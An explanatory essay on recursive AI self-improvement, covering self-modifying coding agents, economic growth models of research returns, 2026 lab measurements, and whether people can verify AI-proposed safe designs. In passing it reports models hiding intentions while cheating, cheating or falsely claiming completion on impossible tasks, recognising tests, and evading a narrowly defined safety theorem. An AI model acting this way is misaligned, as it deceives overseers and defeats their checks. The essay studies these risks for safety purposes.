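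The improvements often worked with other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only 36.8% with that model, against 35.6% for the starting agent, so some of the gains were specific to the model or the benchmark.

The machine could not change its model, its tests, the way it chose parents, or the step in which o1 proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues considered letting it rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but left that for future work.

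### What people have built since

Some of the same researchers later built a version that can also edit the procedure for proposing changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the original machine relied on the fact that changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. An agent that gets better at programming should therefore also get better at changing itself, but one that gets better at writing poetry probably won't.

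Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents that had evolved on other tasks could improve a new agent that grades answers to mathematical olympiad problems. Agents from the original design produced almost no improvement in 50 attempts, even when people had adapted the design to the earlier tasks, while agents from the new design produced a substantial improvement. The agents from the new design had developed methods that are useful in any field, such as keeping notes and tracking which changes worked. This is better evidence of recursion than a rising programming score. But the new system still uses a frozen model and fixed tests, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

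Other successors change different parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent partly by its descendants, because an agent that scores well does not always produce descendants that do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before making a change, whereas the original usually used one agent's failure. *HELIX* (2026) improves the model and the surrounding code together, so the weights are no longer frozen.

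These systems' gains may owe less to self-improvement than their names suggest. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison with equal budgets in which automatically rewriting an agent's code did not consistently beat using more computing power on each task. It also describes an earlier program, STOP, that improves other programs and then itself. STOP's performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so whether the loop helped depended on the model, which STOP never changes.

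### Two things to measure

Two questions with measurable answers would be more useful than "does the AI improve itself?" The first is how much human work remains in the research process. Drexler distinguishes three kinds of involvement: taking part in the research, guiding it by setting goals and assessing results, and monitoring it for danger. Of these, only taking part necessarily makes the research wait for people. A company could count the hours its staff spend on steps the AI cannot skip, or leave some projects to the AI and see how much they slow down. During a two-week run, the Darwin Gödel Machine chose and made its own changes, although people had set the goal and could inspect the record.

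The second question is how well people understand the results. To test this, reviewers could predict what a change will do before anyone runs it, or look for faults that a colleague has planted. For a new model, they could predict how it will behave in situations that its makers have not tested. Drexler thinks that monitoring need not slow research down, but monitoring is only useful if the monitors can understand what they see. Reviewers who can read 80 versions of a small program could not keep up with thousands of changes a day.

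The amount of human work that goes into a system can be a poor guide to how well people can read the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs hardly any human work during a run, yet an engineer can read every change it makes. A team that trains a large model without help from AI can barely read what it ends up with. A rule against self-modification would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine but allow the large model, even though the large model is harder to read.

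## How much research speed is lost without self-improvement

An AI assistant that does not improve itself gets no better at research, even if it spends all its time discovering how to build better AI. A self-improving system can use those discoveries to work faster. How much faster depends on whether each improvement speeds up research enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. Economists already have a model for this.

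### A growth model for research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its main quantity is software efficiency, *A*. If a company learns to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Writing *R* for research effort, a common form of the model is

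*dA/dt* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder. Phil Goetz raised these diminishing returns as an objection to Yudkowsky in 2008. If β is 0, the same team takes equally long for every doubling of *A*, and if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

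What matters most is the ratio of the two, *r* = λ/β, known as the returns to research.

With a frozen assistant, *R* stays fixed. If *A* starts at 1 and initially rises at speed *c*, then *A* = (1 + β*ct*)^(1/β), which grows as a power of time. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

If the AI does the research and also benefits from it, *R* grows with *A*. The simplest assumption is that they grow in proportion, for example because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then the percentage growth rate, (*dA/dt*)/*A*, equals *A*^(λ−β). If *r* is above 1, this rate rises with *A* and growth accelerates. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down, though it is still faster than if *R* had stayed constant.

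### Short races and long ones

Suppose β is 1, *A* starts at 1, and people working without AI add one unit of *A* per unit of time. A frozen assistant makes them four times as fast. A self-improving system starts at the same speed as people without AI, but its research effort then grows with *A*.

| | Time to reach *A* = 10 | Time to reach *A* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 9 | 99 |
| People with the frozen assistant | 2.25 | 24.75 |
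| Self-improving system, *r* = 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Self-improving system, *r* = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-improving system, *r* = 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The assistant's times are 9/4 and 99/4. For the self-improving system at *r* = 1, the equation becomes *dA/dt* = *A*, so *A* = *e*^*t* and the times are ln 10 and ln 100.

A good frozen assistant can be ahead at first, but it eventually falls behind. At *r* = 0.7 it stays ahead until *A* is about 21, at *r* = 1 until about 10, and at *r* = 1.4 until about 6. With *r* = 1.4, the equation makes *A* infinite after 2.5 time units, so it must stop being accurate before then.

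The example is a little odd at *r* = 1.4, because with β at 1, λ has to be 1.4, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles their speed. Setting λ to 1 and β to 5/7 is a more plausible way to get the same *r*. The assistant then takes 1.5 and 9.0 time units, while the self-improving system takes 1.7 and 2.6, so the pattern is the same.

The assistant's head start matters much more than these details. If the self-improving system also begins at four times the human speed, all its times fall to a quarter of those in the table, and it leads from the beginning. So the table fits a race between a team with a good assistant and a rival whose self-improving system starts out weak. It overstates how well the assistant compares when a company already has a good model and is deciding whether to freeze it.

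People could also upgrade the model in steps. Suppose that *r* is 1 and that each time *A* doubles, people replace the model with a new one that uses everything learned so far, keeping it fixed between upgrades. Starting at the unassisted speed, *A* takes 3.25 time units to reach 10 and about 6.6 to reach 100, compared with 2.3 and 4.6 for continuous improvement. Stepwise upgrades therefore keep most of the benefit of recursion, which supports Drexler's view that a ban on self-modification would slow research only a little. But a model that helps build its replacement is not an assistant in the strict sense, and research with a strict assistant would still suffer the full slowdown.

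### From software efficiency to safety ideas

All of this describes research on making AI more capable, because *A* measures saved computing power. Applying the model to safety research requires several more assumptions. Safety ideas would have to add up on a single scale, so that "ten times as much progress" means something. Extra effort would have to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, and new ideas would have to get harder to find at a similar rate. If a safe design depends on one insight that nobody has had, there may be no steady progress for the equation to describe.

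The model would also need a second equation for the AI's knowledge of safety, which is a separate quantity from its capability. A self-improving AI's research effort grows with its capability, but its safety research speeds up only as far as that capability carries over. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think it plausible that AI will accelerate on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and programming, without accelerating elsewhere.

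If the search for a safe design consists mostly of tasks like that, the table is a reasonable guide. If it depends more on judgement, less of the capability carries over, so freezing the assistant would slow safety research less than the table suggests. Any time that people spend checking results would reduce the loss further. But the rival would still develop its dangerous system at the speed in the table.

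Nobody knows how much more research a safe design needs. If Peter McCluskey is right that people already have most of the necessary ideas, little research remains, and an AI that does not improve itself may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think a great deal more is needed.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* from the history of human research. If efficiency and effort have grown at steady rates *g_A* and *g_R*, then *R*^λ · *A*^(−β) must have stayed constant. This requires λ*g_R* = β*g_A*, so *r* = *g_A*/*g_R*.

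Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled each year. They put *r* at about ln 3/ln 3, or 1, because staff numbers at the leading companies and computing power for experiments each grew about as fast. This is on the threshold, and the inputs are very uncertain. Other estimates they cite for efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of making a model. With the same growth in effort, those figures would give an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1.

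Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done the most to turn *r* into forecasts. In 2025 its researcher Tom Davidson and the forecaster Daniel Eth argued that *r* could plausibly be high enough for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI algorithms and data while the amount of hardware stays fixed. In a second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of such an explosion. They let *r* range from about 0.4 to 3.6. They also had to guess how much research would speed up when AI first took it over completely, and how far software could improve before it reached its limits.

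Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They call their model very basic and put little faith in its exact numbers. A frozen assistant would not lose all of this progress. If it could do the whole research job, it would still provide the initial speed-up and would miss only the acceleration after that.

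One criticism of these estimates is that they depend on growth in computing power that would not continue during a software explosion. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then builds bigger computers, the added computing power makes the discovery look better than it was. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the criticism but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in between.

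In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company's 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. But if the company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only the 2025 amount of computing power (10²⁵), the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that one, a gain of only 2.5 times. Using the second figure cuts the estimated growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold of 1.

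It is also unclear how much past progress came from the kind of work that AI researchers would speed up. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. AI can help filter and clean data, but if a good part of the gain came from collecting more human-written text, a million AI researchers could not simply repeat it.

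### When experiments are the limit

AIs doing research would need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If AI labour becomes a hundred times as plentiful and the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

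More thought might make up for fewer experiments, for instance if they are better chosen. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. It is above 1 if a company can largely make up for scarce computing power with more labour, and below 1 if it can't. In their baseline version, the two were substitutes. In a second version, which allowed for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models do, they were complements. Data from four companies were not enough to settle which version is right.

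The value of self-improvement depends heavily on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and labour *L* and computing power *E* are equally important, then *R* = 2*LE*/(*L* + *E*). With *E* fixed at 1, an assistant that quadruples the labour makes research only 1.6 times as fast, and unlimited labour would only double the speed. When λ and β are both 1, the frozen assistant takes 5.6 time units to reach *A* = 10, while a self-improving system that starts at the unassisted speed takes 5.7. To reach *A* = 100, the frozen assistant takes 62 time units and the self-improving system takes 52.

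If the critics are right about computing power, AI will help less than its supporters hope, whether or not it improves itself, but giving up self-improvement will slow research very little. Supporters of an assistant that does not improve itself should probably welcome a shortage of computers, provided their competitors face it too.

Some bottlenecks might appear only after a burst of rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts cost the same at first, making one of them free halves the total cost, and then progress stalls until AI learns to help with the other. Efficiency gains can also have a ceiling. If the low-level programs that run a chip already use 50% of its capacity, research can at most double their efficiency.

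A company can also buy more chips and use them to run more copies of the same frozen model and more experiments. If *r* is 1 and total research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year, even though no individual AI researcher gets any better. Human research has kept up its pace so far in the same way, by adding people and computers faster than the problems got harder. This could work for an assistant too, for as long as somebody pays for the chips.

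### What companies measured in 2026

We cannot tell from historical estimates what happens once AI does much of the research, so the more interesting evidence comes from companies where this has begun. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found little sign of a self-improvement loop and reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

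A steady trend is evidence against a strong feedback loop, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference, because progress might have slowed without AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. Better research tools can also speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a frozen assistant would be a pure example.

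In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view. The News International reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have meant any use of AI to help build AI, which would fit the October report. Without a figure for how much longer the same gains would have taken otherwise, his remark is not much evidence about how strong the loop is.

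In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki of OpenAI released the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and follow instructions, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

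One would expect this if AI had started to speed up AI research, but also if OpenAI had fixed a problem. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around that time as two years of research coming to fruition.

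The older figures partly support this explanation. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss then changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the slow average before 2026 combines a long plateau with an early drop that came before AI could do much AI research. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, and mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, and expects capabilities to keep accelerating.

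Loss also leaves out capability gains made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (the 95% range was 35% to 75%). A company could therefore have a strong feedback loop in reinforcement learning that would not appear in its loss curve.

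In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), shared the company's loss curve. Loss falls over time there too, and Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The next day, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR suggested a possible reason why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while broader measures of capability had not, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model that is better at predicting the next word might not be better to the same degree at reasoning through a problem over thousands of words.

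Progress on capability scores has also sped up at times, and AI research assistants may not be the cause there either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. People have credited coding agents for Anthropic's speedup but not for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. He suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from reasoning training, which reached Anthropic later.

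That is a good reason not to count every bend in a curve as recursive self-improvement, but the feedback loop could still be strong. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

### What another point of capability is worth

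How much freezing an AI assistant slows research depends on how much a better one would speed it up. Measurements of researchers' productivity isolate this better than trends in loss and capability, which reflect too many other changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which gives a figure of about four times. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

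These figures are rough, and a programmer who works four times as fast does not make the whole company's research four times as fast. Still, they suggest that the worked example's assumption that a frozen assistant quadruples the speed of research is optimistic but not absurd for the models of mid-2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the productivity figures to estimate the strength of the loop. The worked example assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, which is just enough to keep growth from slowing when *r* is 1. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so for the loop to sustain itself, each point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

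On that estimate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 50%, and AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. In the worked example, with *r* at 1, a self-improving system with this weaker feedback loop would take 3.9 time units to reach *A* = 10 and 13.9 to reach 100. The frozen assistant would take 2.25 and 24.75 units, so it would still reach 10 sooner but take longer to reach 100.

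Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been increasing. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming.

Even at 9% a point, a team that freezes its assistant eventually loses a lot of research speed. If its competitors' models gain ten points, their research becomes about 2.4 times as productive as it would have been with the old model. GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released within a year of each other, were 22 points apart. A team could freeze its assistant for a few months without falling too far behind, but after several years it would need either to have started close to a safe design or to have competitors who had also agreed to stop.

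A company could measure the lost speed much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. The company could give some teams the newest model and others last year's, and compare what they achieve. Including safety teams would also show whether a better model speeds up their work as much as everyone else's.

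## Whether people could recognise a safe design proposed by an AI

Estimates of research speed count work as finished once the AI has produced it, but people still have to judge whether a proposed design is safe. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 designs, of which 10 are safe, and reviewers judge each one correctly 95% of the time. They will approve nine or ten of the safe designs and about 50 of the unsafe ones, so roughly five out of six approved designs will be unsafe. A faster assistant would produce more designs, but the same proportion of the approved ones would be unsafe.

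Jan Leike's plan for automating alignment research relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to think of. That is true of some kinds of research but much more doubtful of others.

### Scores, experiments, proofs and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they check whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the data, or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they cannot use experiments or formal methods when they need an answer, so they have to rely on thought and argument. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

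For an assistant, it is worth separating mathematics from the rest of normal science, because a computer can check a proof by itself.

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The checker is itself a program, and AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche never accepts a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. To check this result, people have to read the theorem's statement and run the proof through a different checker. They also have to notice that the theorem covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Because of this gap, Lean's developers produced a second version in another programming language,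 whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

Carlsmith's examples of empirical safety research include a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that a model trained not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning keeps cheating but hides the intention. Another team could check this by repeating the training on a different model and counting how often it cheats, using a test that doesn't rely on its written reasoning. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, and researchers can examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about people's ability to judge this kind of work when an AI does it, though this is harder than reading a score.

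An example of conceptual research is the 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training might produce a model with a different goal from the one its makers were training it for. Readers at the time could look for gaps in the argument, but they had no model to test it on. Researchers have since found ways to test some ideas like this. With a design for a superintelligence, though, people may need the answer before any test is possible, and Carlsmith thinks humanity's record at judging such questions is weak, because philosophers and futurists go on disagreeing for a very long time.

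### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the most favourable case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds during working hours, a person would need more than twenty years to finish it.

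It took about a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
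4. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the proof. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could properly follow why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another successful machine check and offers a human-readable guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide's draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

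Supporters of an AI assistant would like to see just this in safety research. People accepted a result they could never have checked by reading it, without having to trust Claude at all. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, it hardly matters what its proof looks like, as long as there is one. Proofs about software used to take too much work for most purposes. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. AI can now do much of the work of proving.

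### Stating the right theorem

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

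Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the slip. A slip that makes a theorem easier is worse, because the proof succeeds and people believe they have a stronger result than they do. People can be misled in a similar way without any slip. When OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

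The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect because Mathlib already had all the definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 extra lines. An AI system has produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked. A working proof is reasonable evidence when experts already believe the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It would be poor evidence that a definition of safety is right, because leaving out some kinds of harm makes an AI easier to prove safe.

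Nobody has defined what it means for an AI to be safe with anything like the precision of the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann stated in 1859. A company that wanted a proof that its AI would never send private data out of the building without approval would have to define "private", "send" and "approval". If "send" meant using a network connection, the AI could persuade an employee to carry the data out on a memory stick, and the theorem would still be true. The company would also need a mathematical description of the AI, its users and its computers, and the proof would hold in practice only as far as that description was accurate.

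Narrower theorems would still be useful. For example, a proof that a program cannot escape its sandbox through a software fault would make an assistant safer to run. But a better theorem-prover doesn't solve the problem Karnofsky raised, that a proof can be correct and still use the wrong definition of safety.

### How honest research could mislead

Much of the evidence for a safe design would therefore have to come from experiments and arguments. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that if AI does this research, people could end up with a convincing case that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI attempts sabotage. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next. The research feeds into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next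 generation is not scheming. If that probability looks high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors.

The argument depends on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for marking the answers. People can do some of these easily, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. Other fuzzy tasks are "hard to supervise", meaning that people make systematic errors in judging the answers. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, without good evidence for it. They could correct this error because Albert Michelson and Edward Morley were able to run an experiment in 1887, and the error harmed nobody in the meantime. A company that wrongly decides its AI is safe may not get the chance to discover its mistake and try again.

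Bowkis and colleagues think two hard-to-supervise tasks matter most. One is judging how far experimental results apply to the AI that people actually care about. Researchers cannot put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they instead use honesty tests, readings from inside the model, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave.

The other is adding up evidence when the pieces depend on one another. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and you thought the two equally likely before reading them. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming drops to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would be as likely as a safe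 one to produce these results. Then the chance of scheming is about 9%, even if each paper is otherwise sound, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would not bring it down.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch:

- Companies train AI partly on people's approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
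- AI makes mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model that is taking it.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots.
- AI can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between the papers become harder to spot.
- A solution for superintelligence might rest on arguments that no person can follow.

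The first of these is probably the most important, because it gets worse as people train the AI harder. But the paper has no direct measurement of whether reviewers miss more errors in AI's research than in human research. It cites companies' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models present bad work as good, but not that people would be fooled, since a claim to have done something impossible is easy to catch.

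*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper, suggests testing whether safety researchers can spot flaws in AI output by giving them faulty output without warning them and counting how many notice. If they miss simple flaws, they will presumably miss subtle ones. The paper's author now thinks the experiment mostly wouldn't work as designed, but something like it might.

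### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to an overall safety assessment. It argues, in a chain of eight claims, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One of the claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for this: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular way it trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each kind alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

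This is the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic concedes in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the test results are less reassuring, and so is much of the experience with earlier models, which Anthropic tested in similar ways. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about a report on an earlier model. Anthropic also included Claude's review of its argument, which can reveal mistakes but is hardly independent evidence that Claude is safe.

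Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

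That review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR then got far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Other experts can't easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

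The experts agreed on the main conclusion, but largely for a reason that will no longer hold as models become more capable. Assessments will then have to depend more on whether the models are aligned, and the reviewers found the argument weakest on that point. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show that models are aligned or only that training taught them to do well on such tests.

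People can correct smaller misjudgements as they go. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models.

### Remedies, and some replies

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to get AI to do hard-to-supervise work well. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can mark. A company that wants AI to design a good test of honesty could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI learns the wrong thing. People also can't check whether the skill carried over unless they can judge the new tests.

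The other is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise AI. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the human judge might only have to decide the one point on which the rest depends. But that point may itself be a matter of judgement. Debate was also designed for chains of logic, where each step either holds or doesn't, and it has no good way to combine many probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on questions that only experts can answer, or by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another to find. They would also like AI to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly.

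Carlsmith had already answered some of this a year earlier. He points out that the assistant only has to match the best human researchers, and people judge each other's research all the time. Anyone who thinks people could find a safe design unaided must also think they would recognise one. This is important when comparing the assistant with human researchers working alone, who would have to do the same fuzzy tasks with the same faulty judgement. Carlsmith acknowledges, though, that human researchers' work has an advantage, because people usually have good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer.

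He therefore wants people to examine the process that produced the research as well as the research itself. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't have made it up. Similarly, people can study how an AI behaves on problems whose answers they can check, to judge how far to trust it on problems whose answers they can't. If an AI trained on the easiest physics problems also does well on harder ones, that is some evidence of how it will do on even harder problems. A frozen assistant's behaviour is easier to study, because reviewers have time to learn its typical mistakes.

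Carlsmith also thinks experiments could help people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. He expects automated researchers to run huge numbers of such tests. The tests would not show that a method still works on questions whose answers nobody knows, but a team that had run them would be in a far better position than one relying on intuition.

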